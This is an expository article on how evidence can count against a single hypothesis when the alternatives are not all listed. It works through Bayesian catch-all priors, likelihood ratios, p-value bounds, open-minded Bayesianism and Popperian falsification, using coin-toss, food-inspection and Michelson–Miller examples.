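# Evidence against a single hypothesis: Bayesian updating, falsification and null-hypothesis testing

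## What it takes for evidence to count against a hypothesis

In statistics and the philosophy of science, evidence against a hypothesis is an observation that gives a reason to doubt it. The easiest cases have two rival hypotheses and an observation that is more likely under one than the other. Often, though, a researcher has worked out only one hypothesis in enough detail to test and cannot list all the alternatives. This problem also arises with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and claims about what AI systems can do, where few people spell out the alternatives. Researchers have three long-established approaches. In Bayesian updating, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, they revise the probability of a hypothesis as observations come in. In falsification, which the philosopher Karl Popper defended, they look for observations that the hypothesis rules out. In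 null-hypothesis testing, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson later recast, they calculate how often data at least as extreme as theirs would occur if the hypothesis were true.

### Why improbability is not enough

A low probability under a hypothesis is not enough on its own for a result to count against that hypothesis. Suppose that someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The hypothesis is that the coin is fair, so that each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads, whatever the other tosses did. If the coin is fair, the exact sequence that came up had a probability of 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. Every other sequence of 100 tosses has the same probability, including those with exactly 50 heads. If a probability that small were enough to count against fairness, every possible sequence would count against it.

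Even if we count heads and ignore their order, no fixed cut-off on probability separates suspicious outcomes from harmless ones. A fair coin gives exactly 60 heads in 100 tosses with probability 0.011, and exactly 50, the most probable count, with probability 0.080. In a million tosses the most probable count is 500,000, but its probability is only 0.0008. That perfectly balanced result is less than a tenth as probable as the suspicious 60 heads in 100.

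The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys argued in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, that if mere improbability were the criterion, "any hypothesis whatever would be rejected". The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, explains why this would happen even to good probabilistic theories. Such a theory makes many predictions, each with a high probability. If the predicted events are independent, the probability that they all come true is the product of their individual probabilities, which shrinks towards zero as the number of predictions grows. In his example, a roulette wheel has a 1/38 probability of landing on double zero. In 3,800 spins, the ball lands there exactly 100 times, which is the expected number, but the exact order of results still had a minute probability.

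Some improbable results rightly arouse suspicion. Jeffreys mentions the bridge player who reports a hand of thirteen cards all in one suit. The report is suspicious because a lie or a botched shuffle would lead to it far more often than a fair deal would, and nobody has a comparable explanation for an ordinary mixed hand. The hand's probability in a fair deal, about 1 in 635 billion, cannot be the reason, because every other particular hand is equally probable.

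An improbable observation can even favour the hypothesis that made it improbable. Sober takes an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which a valet fetches one of two urns. In one urn 2 per cent of the balls are white, and in the other only 0.0001 per cent are. The first ball drawn from the urn he fetches is white. This supports the hypothesis that he fetched the urn with 2 per cent white balls, because the draw, though unlikely under that hypothesis, is 20,000 times as probable as it would be with the other urn.

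Sober concludes that evidence is comparative, and he criticises significance tests for ignoring this. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2015), in *Sir Harold Jeffreys’ (tail area) one-liner*, defends the tests but agrees that improbability alone doesn't indicate anything. She argues that a tester first needs a measure of the distance between data and hypothesis that tends to be larger the further the hypothesis is from the truth. For a coin that may favour heads, the tester could use the number of heads above 50, but not the probability of the exact sequence. The two sides still disagree about how much one must say about the alternatives.

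### The basic terms, on the same coin

A *hypothesis* here is a claim precise enough to assign probabilities to possible observations. Statisticians also call it a model. "The coin is fair" is a hypothesis in this sense, but "something is wrong with the coin" is too vague for anyone to calculate how probable 60 heads would be. Philosophers call a vague claim like this, which covers everything the specific hypotheses leave out, the catch-all.

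The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what happened. It is 0.0108 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair and 0.0812 for the hypothesis that each toss has a 0.6 chance of heads. The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1995), in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, warns that a likelihood is not a probability of the hypothesis. The likelihoods of rival hypotheses need not add up to one, and neither figure alone shows how believable its hypothesis is. The useful quantity is the *likelihood ratio*, the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under another. Here it is about 7.5 in favour of the 0.6 coin.

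This ratio is also the same whether we use the exact sequence or only the count of heads. The sequence had probability 7.9 × 10^-31 on the fair coin and 5.9 × 10^-30 on the 0.6 coin, and the quotient is again 7.5. To get the probability of the count, we multiply both likelihoods by the number of orders in which sixty heads can fall, about 1.4 × 10^28, which cancels in the ratio. Jeffreys resolved the puzzle by comparing hypotheses, which cancels the small factors that reduce the probability of the data equally under every hypothesis.

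Both of these hypotheses are *simple*, meaning that each fixes the probability of every possible result. "The coin is biased by some unknown amount" is *composite* because it combines many simple hypotheses, each with a different chance of heads between 0 and 1. Across them, the probability of 60 heads ranges from almost 0 to 0.081, so the composite hypothesis has no likelihood until we choose weights and average these probabilities. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, the average is 1/101, or 0.0099, slightly less than the probability for a fair coin. A likelihood ratio that contains such an average is a *Bayes factor*.

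The *model class* is the set of hypotheses that one considers. For coins, it usually contains every hypothesis on which the tosses are independent and share one chance of heads. The population geneticist Stephan Schiffels (2017), in *Hypothesis testing without Alternatives*, calls this the Bernoulli class. The order of the tosses does not help to distinguish between hypotheses in this class. If the 100 tosses had strictly alternated between heads and tails, there would be 50 heads, and no hypothesis in the class would fit better than fairness. Yet anyone who saw the sequence would suspect a mechanism that reverses each toss, which is a hypothesis outside the class.

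Within the class, each hypothesis has a *prior*, its probability before one takes the evidence into account, and a *posterior*, its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of another:

P(fair | data) / P(rival | data) = P(fair) / P(rival) × P(data | fair) / P(data | rival)

The vertical bar means "given". In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The table applies this rule to the 60 heads. Each row compares the hypothesis with a different rival, starting from even odds.

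| Chance of heads under the rival | Rival's likelihood | Likelihood ratio, fair to rival | Posterior of fairness, from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.000024 | 444 | 0.998 |
| 0.6 | 0.081 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.0085 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.0000023 | 4,700 | 0.9998 |

The same data lower the probability that the coin is fair if the only alternative is that it lands heads with probability 0.6, and raise it if the only alternative is 0.7. Without an alternative, data cannot change the probability, because, as Schiffels points out, a hypothesis considered alone always has a posterior of 100 per cent.

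Comparing a hypothesis with rivals also fails if any rival is allowed. Schiffels relays Jaynes's "sure-thing hypothesis", which says that the exact sequence of tosses observed was bound to occur. Whatever the sequence, this hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, which is 2^100 times that of the fair-coin hypothesis. Unless it has a very low prior or is left out of the model class, comparison with rivals counts against every hypothesis, just as improbability alone did.

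### Four questions in one phrase

People who say that evidence counts against a hypothesis may mean that the hypothesis is false, that it is less probable than before, that it fits the evidence worse than a rival does, or that we should stop using it. The 60 heads support some of these claims but not others.

Sixty heads do not show that the coin is unfair, since a fair coin gives exactly that count about once in every 92 runs of 100 tosses. Fisher said that after a very improbable result, either a rare chance has occurred or the theory is not true. Sober accepts this but denies that it amounts to evidence against the theory, because either could still be the case. He makes an exception for hypotheses that entail an observation. The 40 tails refute the hypothesis that the coin has heads on both sides, even without a rival hypothesis to compare it with, provided that the tosses were recorded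 correctly.

Evidence can lower the probability of a hypothesis without coming close to refuting it. Suppose the coin came from a batch in which 999 coins in 1,000 are fair and the remaining one has a 0.6 chance of heads. The prior odds of 999 to 1 in favour of fairness shrink by a factor of 7.5 to about 133 to 1, and the probability of fairness drops from 0.999 to 0.993. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) equates evidence with a change in confidence, so by its definition this is evidence against fairness, even though fairness is still close to certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) distinguishes incremental evidence, the size of the change, from total evidence, which the resulting probability reflects. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) makes a similar division. It uses the posterior divided by the prior to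 give the direction of the evidence, with any value below 1 counting against the hypothesis, and the posterior itself to help measure the strength. For this coin the quotient is 0.994, just below 1, so the evidence counts against fairness.

According to the encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of*, data lower the probability of a hypothesis only if they are less probable under that hypothesis than they are overall, which requires some alternative to make them more probable. A low likelihood is therefore not enough by itself. The overall probability of the data is the average of the likelihoods across the model class, weighted by the priors, so changing the class or the priors can change whether the same data count against the hypothesis.

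Fit, by contrast, requires no priors when the hypotheses are simple. Fairness fits the 60 heads worse than the 0.6 coin does, by the factor of 7.5. No other member of the Bernoulli class would widen the gap, because the best-fitting member is always the one whose chance of heads equals the observed proportion. Schiffels gives the example of 55 heads in 100, where the best-fitting member has a likelihood of 0.08 against 0.048 for fairness, a ratio of less than 2. The best-fitting member has an unfair advantage, since one picks it after seeing the data. Fitting better than a rival also proves little about whether a hypothesis is true. Fairness fits the 60 heads better than the 0.8 coin does by a factor of 4,700, and both may be false.

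Whether to stop using a hypothesis is a practical decision that depends on what would replace it. *The Hypothesis-Testing Philosophy of Harold Jeffreys Expressed As a 13-Word Slogan* quotes Jeffreys to the effect that a test has to establish whether any suggested alternative is likely to represent future data better than the null hypothesis (the single hypothesis under test), not whether the null is altogether satisfactory. Someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.6 after seeing 60 heads will forecast later tosses better only if the coin's true chance of heads is above about 0.55. If the true chance is 0.51, the coin is not fair, but 0.5 is still a better forecast than 0.6. The decision also depends on the consequences of error, so a casino has reason to withdraw a coin that a football referee could keep.

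### Three answers to the puzzle

In Bayesian updating, 60 heads count against the hypothesis that a coin is fair if they are less probable under that hypothesis than on average under the alternatives, weighted by their prior probabilities. In falsification, 60 heads don't contradict fairness, because a fair coin can produce them, so they count against it only if a rule agreed beforehand treats results this improbable as ruled out. In null-hypothesis testing, they count against fairness if a fair coin would rarely give a result at least as far from the expected number of heads. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give such a result. A newer method measures evidence by betting against the hypothesis, and statisticians call the payoff of a suitable bet an e-value.

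## Bayesian posteriors and the alternatives nobody has listed

The odds form of Bayes' rule compares two hypotheses and ignores everything else that might be true. To find the probability of a single hypothesis H after some evidence E, we need a longer form:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)]

The difficult term is the last one, the probability of the evidence if H is false. "H is false" makes no predictions of its own. We have to split it into specific rivals H1, H2 and so on, and average their likelihoods, giving each rival a weight equal to its share of the prior probability of not-H:

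P(E | not-H) = P(H1 | not-H) × P(E | H1) + P(H2 | not-H) × P(E | H2) + …

The weights can determine whether the evidence counts for or against a hypothesis. In the example of 60 heads in 100 tosses, with a prior of 0.5 for fairness, suppose that every unfair coin has a chance of heads of either 0.6 or 0.8. If the two kinds are equally common, the average likelihood of the alternatives is 0.041, and the probability of fairness falls to 0.21. If nine in ten unfair coins have a 0.8 chance of heads, the average is 0.0081, and the probability of fairness rises to 0.57.

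With coins we can name the rivals. Ohkubo (2021), in *Revisiting the two predominant statistical problems*, borrows an example from Sober in which we can't. If H is the general theory of relativity, not-H covers every other possible theory of gravity, including those no physicist has thought of. Nobody can calculate how probable an observation would be on average across all of them.

Physicists could average over the rivals they know and treat the result as an approximation. Ohkubo rejects this, citing the philosopher Branden Fitelson, because a single theory that looks improbable can have a huge influence on the average. In the coin example, if a rival has only 1 per cent of the prior for "not fair" but makes 60 heads certain, it adds 0.01 to the average likelihood, nearly as much as the likelihood of fairness, 0.0108.

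Statisticians often avoid the problem by letting the rivals be the other members of a family of hypotheses, such as all possible chances of heads, which makes the average exact. But Ohkubo points out that the result is a degree of belief that H is true only for someone who thinks the family contains the truth, and many researchers don't think their models do, even approximately.

Philosophers of science call the missing theories *unconceived alternatives*. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, finds the same gap in criminal trials, where defendants sometimes argue that "something else happened" without saying what. A juror can use the odds form to compare the prosecution's story with the defence's. But a conviction requires a high probability of guilt (proposed thresholds range from 0.9 to 0.99), and the ratio between the two stories gives a probability only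 if they cover all the possibilities. The prosecution's story could be a hundred times as probable as the defence's and still have a probability of only 0.1.

### Evidence as a comparison

In *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski concludes that testing a hypothesis in isolation is a mistake. He multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and calls the product its "goodness". The posterior of a hypothesis is its goodness divided by the total goodness of all the hypotheses, so computing it requires a list of the others. Similarly, he argues, we can't decide whether to adopt a plan from its chance of success until we know how good the best other plans are.

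His practical advice comes from Richards Heuer, who wrote a handbook on reasoning for CIA analysts. Heuer found that asking analysts to state their assumptions achieved little, because they insisted their conclusions followed directly from the data. When he asked them to compare their conclusions with other possibilities, they began to notice the assumptions that had led them to favour one possibility over the others.

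Readers of Demski's essay raised two points that complicate this advice. The first was that "the negation of a hypothesis is not a hypothesis". If a student gets a problem wrong, "she didn't understand the concept" does not explain her mistake, because it doesn't predict any particular answer. The second was that the most important hypothesis may be one nobody can state yet, so we may need a default hypothesis to stand in for it. Demski replied that it is hard to see how a default could represent everything the list omits. He suggested learning a correction from experience instead. Someone who finds that probabilities based on explicit lists are usually overconfident by some amount could adjust for it. This correction requires a record of similar cases, and it doesn't show whether a particular observation favours the unlisted possibilities.

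Other writers accept the comparison between hypotheses but give up the posterior. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed the *law of likelihood* in the 1960s, and the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards and the statistician Richard Royall later developed it. Under this law, evidence E favours H1 over H2 exactly when P(E | H1) is greater than P(E | H2), and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The law does not define evidence for or against a single hypothesis. The calculation uses neither priors nor the catch-all, because the law applies only to hypotheses that assign a probability to the evidence.

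Hacking's *Logic of Statistical Inference* also draws from the law a rule that we should reject a hypothesis if and only if some rival is much better supported. "Much better" means that the likelihood ratio exceeds a critical value, and a larger critical value makes the test more stringent. The likelihood ratio for the 60 heads is 7.5 in favour of the 0.6 coin, so we would reject fairness with a critical value of 5 but not with one of 10. Hacking doesn't specify the critical value. He also assumes a class of distributions that contains the true one, because without it the sure-thing hypothesis would lead us to reject everything else.

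### Barnard against "something else"

A dispute about the catch-all arose in the discussion of *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice*, a lecture published in 1962 by Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics. In the excerpt *The “catch-all” factor*, the statistician George Barnard argued that probabilities add up to one only if we have taken every possibility into account, and that we can never list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. If we allow for hypotheses we have not thought of, we no longer know what to divide by, and probability loses its advantage over likelihood.

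Savage answered that we can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of a given observation under "something else" is likely to be especially vague, but he thought that this hypothesis would usually be very improbable. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. It might turn to vapour without melting, or soften gradually as glass does. An experimenter can still use Bayes' theorem to find the probabilities of the possible melting points, assuming that it has one, without saying how the thermometer would behave otherwise.

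Barnard thought such conditional answers were not enough. He asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else", and answered, "We do not know." His argument doesn't invalidate Savage's melting-point calculation, but it shows that the calculation can't give the probability that californium melts at all.

Barnard acknowledged that likelihood, his preferred measure, can't give the odds on H1 "as against the rest of the universe", which is what people want when they ask whether H1 is true. Mayo, who reprinted the exchange, adds that a comparison may favour one hypothesis over another when there is evidence for neither. She also asks what ratio should count as high, since a ratio of 10 or 50 need not mean the same thing in different cases.

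### A bound from the best-fitting rival

We can sometimes limit the damage that unlisted weights could do without knowing them. An average can't exceed its largest member. If L is the likelihood of the best-fitting rival in the model class, P(E | not-H) is therefore at most L, whatever prior anyone spreads over the rivals. It follows that

P(H | E) ≥ P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × L]

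The psychologist Ward Edwards, with Lindman and Savage, introduced psychologists to bounds of this kind in 1963. For the 60 heads, L is 0.0812, so if we start from even odds, the probability that the coin is fair is still at least 0.12.

Jaynes's *psi-test* uses the same comparison, measuring how much better the best-fitting member of the Bernoulli class fits the data than the hypothesis under test does. If outcome k has probability p_k under the hypothesis and occurs n_k times in n trials, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the sum over all outcomes of n_k × ln(n_k / (n × p_k)). For 60 heads and 40 tails this is 60 × ln 1.2 + 40 × ln 0.8, or about 2.01, which corresponds to the ratio of 7.5. Schiffels starts from even odds and converts the ratio into a posterior. With 55 heads he gets 0.38, very close to the p-value of 0.37. The agreement is a coincidence, since with 60 heads the figures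 are 0.12 and 0.057.

Schiffels also works through an example from Jaynes in which a coin can land on its edge. In 29 tosses it lands heads 14 times, tails 14 times and on its edge once. Ms A, who knows coins, gives the edge a probability of 0.002 and divides the rest equally between heads and tails. Mr B, who has never seen a coin, gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The standard chi-squared statistic, which divides each squared difference between observed and expected counts by the expected count and adds up the results, is 15.3 for Ms A and 11.7 for Mr B. A higher value means a worse fit, so by this measure Mr B's hypothesis fits better. The single edge landing accounts for almost all of Ms A's value, because she expected only 0.058 edge landings.

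The likelihoods, 0.0082 for Ms A's hypothesis and 0.000017 for Mr B's, reverse the order. Schiffels reports a likelihood of 0.027 for the best-fitting rival, but his formula gives 0.056. The posteriors are therefore about 0.13 for Ms A's hypothesis and 0.0003 for Mr B's, instead of his 0.23 and 0.0006. Either way, only Ms A's hypothesis survives the comparison.

The bound is a worst case for the hypothesis, because it gives the entire prior for "not fair" to a rival chosen after seeing the data. Spreading that prior over the rivals before the tosses gives a different answer, as the table shows for the 60 heads.

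| What "not fair" consists of | Average likelihood | Ratio, fair to not fair | Posterior of fairness, from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.6 coin alone | 0.081 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| All chances of heads from 0.5 to 0.7, equally weighted | 0.048 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| The 0.4 and 0.6 coins, equally weighted | 0.041 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| All chances of heads from 0 to 1, equally weighted | 0.0099 | 1.1 | 0.52 |

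The uniform prior in the last row gives a result slightly in favour of fairness because only coins with a chance of heads between 0.5 and about 0.69 fit the data better than a fair coin does, and they have less than a fifth of the prior weight. The rest goes to coins that fit worse, many of which would almost never give 60 heads. So 0.12 is the lowest posterior for fairness that any rival in the class could produce, while 0.52 is the posterior under one opinion about unfair coins. Neither figure suits someone who thinks that unfair coins are usually only slightly unfair.

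Such differences explain why statisticians argue about what a small p-value shows. *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) extended the 1963 work and showed that the posterior or the comparative likelihood can differ from the p-value by an order of magnitude. For the 60 heads, with the uniform prior, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is about nine times the p-value. In large samples, a standard test can even reject a hypothesis that the Bayes factor strongly supports, which is known as Lindley's paradox.

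Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, bound the Bayes factor using only the p-value. When p is below about 0.37, the Bayes factor against the hypothesis is at most 1 / (−e × p × ln p), where e is about 2.718. For the 60 heads this gives roughly 2.3 to 1, so if fairness started at even odds, its posterior probability is at least 0.31. This bound is tighter than 7.5 to 1 because it assumes a condition on how p-values behave when the hypothesis is false, which excludes a rival picked to match the result.

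Defenders of p-values sometimes reply that they have nothing else to use when no alternative is specified. *Testing precise hypotheses*, by James Berger and Mohan Delampady, asks why, if p-values overstate the evidence whenever we know the alternatives, we should suppose that the problem disappears when we don't. Etz reproduces this response in *Sunday Bayes*. It is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the bounds hold for alternatives outside the class used to derive them.

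The best-fitting rival leaves that restriction unsettled. Mortlock, in *The problem(s) with hypothesis tests*, writes the missing likelihood as P(d | ???), where d is the data, and fills the gap with a "just so" model to get a lower bound on the posterior. If the rival is "exactly 60 heads were bound to occur", the bound for fairness falls from 0.12 to 0.011. If the rival is that the exact sequence was bound to occur, the bound is about 8 × 10^-31. Both bounds are correct but useless. Mixtures over all computable hypotheses deal with such tailor-made rivals by giving them tiny priors. We also have to choose a prior for the hypothesis itself, since we assumed even odds only for convenience.

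### Reserving probability for the catch-all

Savage proposed putting "something else" on the list with a small prior. His fellow Bayesian Dennis Lindley defended the idea in the 1962 discussion. He said that a posterior holds among the hypotheses people have suggested, and that if somebody comes along tomorrow with a brilliant new one, we bring it in. Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis would then have a prior of zero one day and more than zero the next. Lindley replied that its prior had never been zero, because he could reserve a probability ε for hypotheses outside the list. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and that naming it with a letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities had "an emotional significance".

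How much the size of the reserve matters depends on how well the listed hypotheses fit. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example in which a food inspector uses test strips to check five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The likelihood of that result is 0.01^5, or 10^-10, for the careful kitchen and 0.2^5, or 0.00032, for the careless one. Starting from even odds, she ends up almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

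Now suppose that she had reserved 1 per cent for "something else" and split the remaining 99 per cent evenly. Write x for the unknown likelihood of "something else". Its posterior is

0.01x / (0.01x + 0.99 × 0.00016)

where 0.00016 is the average likelihood of the two kitchens. If x is 0.0001, the posterior is 0.6 per cent. If x is 1, it is 98 per cent. With the 60 heads, the same 1 per cent reserve beside the fair coin and the 0.6 coin could rise to at most 18 per cent, because the 0.6 coin already explains the result quite well. A small reserve is therefore safe to ignore only when some hypothesis on the list makes the evidence reasonably probable. When every listed hypothesis makes it improbable, the posterior depends almost entirely on x, and x is the number that Barnard said we do not have.

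Lindley could accept this and keep to conditional probabilities. The inspector can still say that a careless kitchen is over three million times as probable as a careful one, since x cancels in that ratio. Barnard also objected to comparing these probabilities between experiments. Suppose two people test two pennies against different sets of alternatives, and each reports a probability of one third that the penny is fair. Lindley said that a third means the same in both cases, and that he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard answered that he should bet only if he knew the condition was true in each case. Egon Pearson suggested that Bayesians start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional and forget it when they reach the answer.

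Evidence can help set the size of the reserve, but not x. Jellema argues that jurors have to presume their list of stories is complete, since they could never reach a verdict otherwise. If the evidence in the case gives good reason to think plausible stories are missing, the presumption fails and guilt is not proven. In practice the reserve is either negligible or large enough to block a conviction, so a juror doesn't need to give it an exact value. This suits a trial, where acquittal is the default, but it is less helpful to a scientist or forecaster who has to state a probability.

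The essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* is a little more permissive. It says that comparing one concrete hypothesis with "something I'm not thinking of" is sometimes enough, but it recommends having at least two that explain most of the evidence. It adds that talk of updating is usually premature without any plausible explanation. A detective who can't imagine how anyone committed the murder can't judge how probable a clue would be if a given suspect were guilty.

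### Adding a theory after the evidence is in

After seeing five positive results, Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that the strips may have been contaminated and would have come out positive whatever the dishes contained. The likelihood of the results under this hypothesis is 1. In the standard Bayesian framework, the results can't support it, even though they obviously seem to, because she had not included it in her model class and it therefore had no prior for the evidence to raise. A related puzzle is the problem of old evidence, which comes from Clark Glymour's observation that facts we already know can't change our probabilities through Bayes' rule.

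Their solution, *open-minded Bayesianism*, adds a second update rule for new hypotheses. The catch-all contains every probability distribution over the possible results that the listed hypotheses leave out. Its prior is above zero, but nobody gives it a value. When someone states a new hypothesis N, we carve it out of the catch-all and give it a prior r, as though it had been on the list from the start. Here r is its share of the probability of the enlarged list. We multiply the old priors on the list by 1 − r and then apply Bayes' rule to the evidence we already have. For each old hypothesis Hi,

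P(N | E) / P(Hi | E) = r × P(E | N) / [(1 − r) × P(Hi) × P(E | Hi)]

where P(Hi) is the prior of Hi on the old list. The ratios between the old hypotheses do not change, because all their priors shrink by the same factor. The new catch-all is whatever remains of the old one, and its unknown prior and likelihood cancel from the ratio.

If the inspector gives all three hypotheses equal priors, r is 1/3, and the probabilities change as follows. The figures in each column are conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true.

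| Hypothesis | Old prior | After five positives | New prior | After the same five positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 0.5 | 0.0000003 | 1/3 | 0.0000000001 |
| Careless kitchen | 0.5 | 0.9999997 | 1/3 | 0.0003 |
| Contaminated strips | not listed | not listed | 1/3 | 0.9997 |

Contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, which had seemed nearly certain. The strips gave no new results in between; only the list of hypotheses and the description of the evidence changed. The inspector had recorded five infected dishes, but she now records only five positive tests because she no longer assumes that the strips work. Adding a hypothesis can thus make a previously favored one improbable, even though the likelihoods of the old hypotheses stay the same.

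The result depends on r. Equal priors are generous to contamination, and an inspector who has used thousands of strips may know how rare it is. If one batch in 1,000 is contaminated, the probability of contamination after the five positives is 86 per cent. If one in 100,000 is contaminated, the probability is only 6 per cent, and the careless kitchen is again the best explanation. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that we set this prior after seeing the evidence and suggest using base rates or other objective information, but many new scientific theories have no base rate. Whoever proposes such a theory already knows the data and may have built the theory to fit them, so a generous r would make it too easy for the sure-thing hypothesis to get the highest posterior probability.

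John Earman, a philosopher of science who had earlier described carving new theories out of a catch-all, worried that each new theory would get a smaller prior as the catch-all's probability was used up, until a new theory had little chance of success. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this happens only if the catch-all starts with a definite prior. They leave its prior unspecified, and it may be as close to 1 as a humble person likes. As a result, every posterior remains conditional on the list of hypotheses. They also describe a *silent* version, which never mentions the catch-all's prior. There the inspector can assign a posterior to the new hypothesis directly, so it is unclear whether the old evidence supports that hypothesis at all. They recommend the silent version for ordinary work and the full calculation, which they call *vocal*, only when the list changes.

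Critics might object that this gives us only conditional beliefs, and that at some point we have to commit ourselves. Wenmackers and Romeijn concede the point. They think a framework with room for new theories can offer nothing more, and that a standard Bayesian who makes the probabilities of the listed hypotheses add up to one is overconfident. Conditional beliefs may be enough for the inspector, who can throw away the strips and test the kitchen again with new ones, but they wouldn't be enough for a juror, who has to reach a verdict.

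The framework also doesn't determine when to look for a new hypothesis. The inspector looked because her results were improbable under both of her hypotheses, when other results would have been more probable. A careless kitchen yields five uninfected dishes about a third of the time, 1,024 times as often as five infected ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn expect surprises like this to usually prompt the search, and they mention measures of predictive performance that might guide it, but their model doesn't include the decision to search.

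## Falsification and why it weakens when predictions are only probable

To update on evidence, a Bayesian needs a likelihood for the alternatives. There is one situation in which their likelihood makes no difference. If a hypothesis rules something out completely and it happens anyway, the hypothesis is false, whatever else may be true. Logicians call this inference *modus tollens*:

If H is true, E occurs. E does not occur. Therefore H is false.

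Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood of H is zero, so its posterior is zero too, unless the alternatives also made the result impossible. The 40 tails refuted the hypothesis that the coin was two-headed in this way.

### Counterexamples and failed searches

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, based his account of science on this inference. No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, because the next one might be white, but a single white raven refutes the claim. He compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines, so one working machine would refute it. Similarly, one AI system that can do a certain task would refute the claim that no AI system can.

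Conversely, one white raven would prove the claim that white ravens exist, but no failed search could refute it, because nobody can search the whole world. Popper therefore called isolated existence claims non-empirical, though he accepted them as parts of a larger theory. For example, chemists looked in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr used his atomic theory to predict several of its properties.

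Popper noted that logic alone does not create this asymmetry. Refuting "all ravens are black" means proving that a non-black raven exists. The asymmetry arises because scientists test their theories against reports of particular events, which can prove existence claims but not universal ones. It also disappears if we limit the claim, since we could refute "there is a white raven on this island" by checking every raven there.

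An unfinished search can still lower the probability of an existence claim. Suppose there is an even chance that one white raven lives on the island. If it does, it is equally likely to be anywhere there, and searchers will see it if they look in the right place. If they search nine-tenths of the island without finding it, the probability that it exists falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. This calculation requires knowing what share of the possible places they have searched, which nobody knows for a claim about the whole universe.

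A refutation also requires us to accept the observation. Popper thought no observation report was certain, because even calling something a glass of water implies how it will behave, which goes beyond what anyone has seen. He also thought scientists should not accept an effect they could not reproduce. He wrote that every experimental physicist knows of apparent effects that last for a while in one laboratory and then vanish.

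### Which assumption is to blame

Hypotheses rarely imply an observation by themselves. To derive a prediction, scientists also need auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, they learn only that the hypothesis or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false. This is the *Duhem–Quine problem*. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised it for physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all of our knowledge.

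Popper agreed that a failed prediction refutes the whole system we derived it from. He thought scientists often had to guess which part to change, and that the faulty part could be an assumption they had considered harmless. Einstein, for example, made progress by changing the concept of simultaneity, which had seemed too obvious to question.

One of Popper's examples shows how physicists deal with the problem. In the 1880s Albert Michelson looked for signs that the earth moves through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, and found none. Special relativity predicts that there are none. Between 1921 and 1926 Dayton Miller repeated the experiment on Mount Wilson in California and got a positive result, although he had earlier reproduced Michelson's negative one. Later tests were negative, and physicists attributed Miller's result to unknown sources of error.

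The philosopher Jon Dorling showed in 1979 how Bayes' rule can divide the blame in such cases. Let T be special relativity and A the assumption that nothing disturbed Miller's apparatus. Suppose, for illustration, that a physicist gives T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and treats them as independent. A positive result is impossible if both are true, and she gives it a probability of 0.5 otherwise.

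| Case | Prior | Likelihood of a positive result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The probability of relativity falls only from 0.9 to 0.78, while that of the assumption about the apparatus falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The assumption's probability falls further because, before the experiment, it was six times as probable that only the assumption was false as that only relativity was.

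The physicist would get the same posteriors from any other likelihood above zero, as long as she used it in all three cases. But she would find it hard to justify using the same one. To say how probable a positive result would be if relativity were false and the apparatus sound, she has to know what would replace relativity. If the ether is stationary and the earth moves through it, Miller should get a positive result. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had proposed instead that motion through the ether shortens the apparatus by just enough to hide the effect, in which case Miller should get a negative result. A likelihood of 0.5 is right if these are the only two rivals and they are equally probable. If the stationary ether without contraction is the only rival, relativity falls to 0.69. If contraction is the only rival, relativity stays at 0.9, because both theories predict a negative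 result and a positive one must come from a faulty apparatus. When a test relies on auxiliary assumptions, the physicist therefore has to consider rival hypotheses, which modus tollens seemed to make unnecessary.

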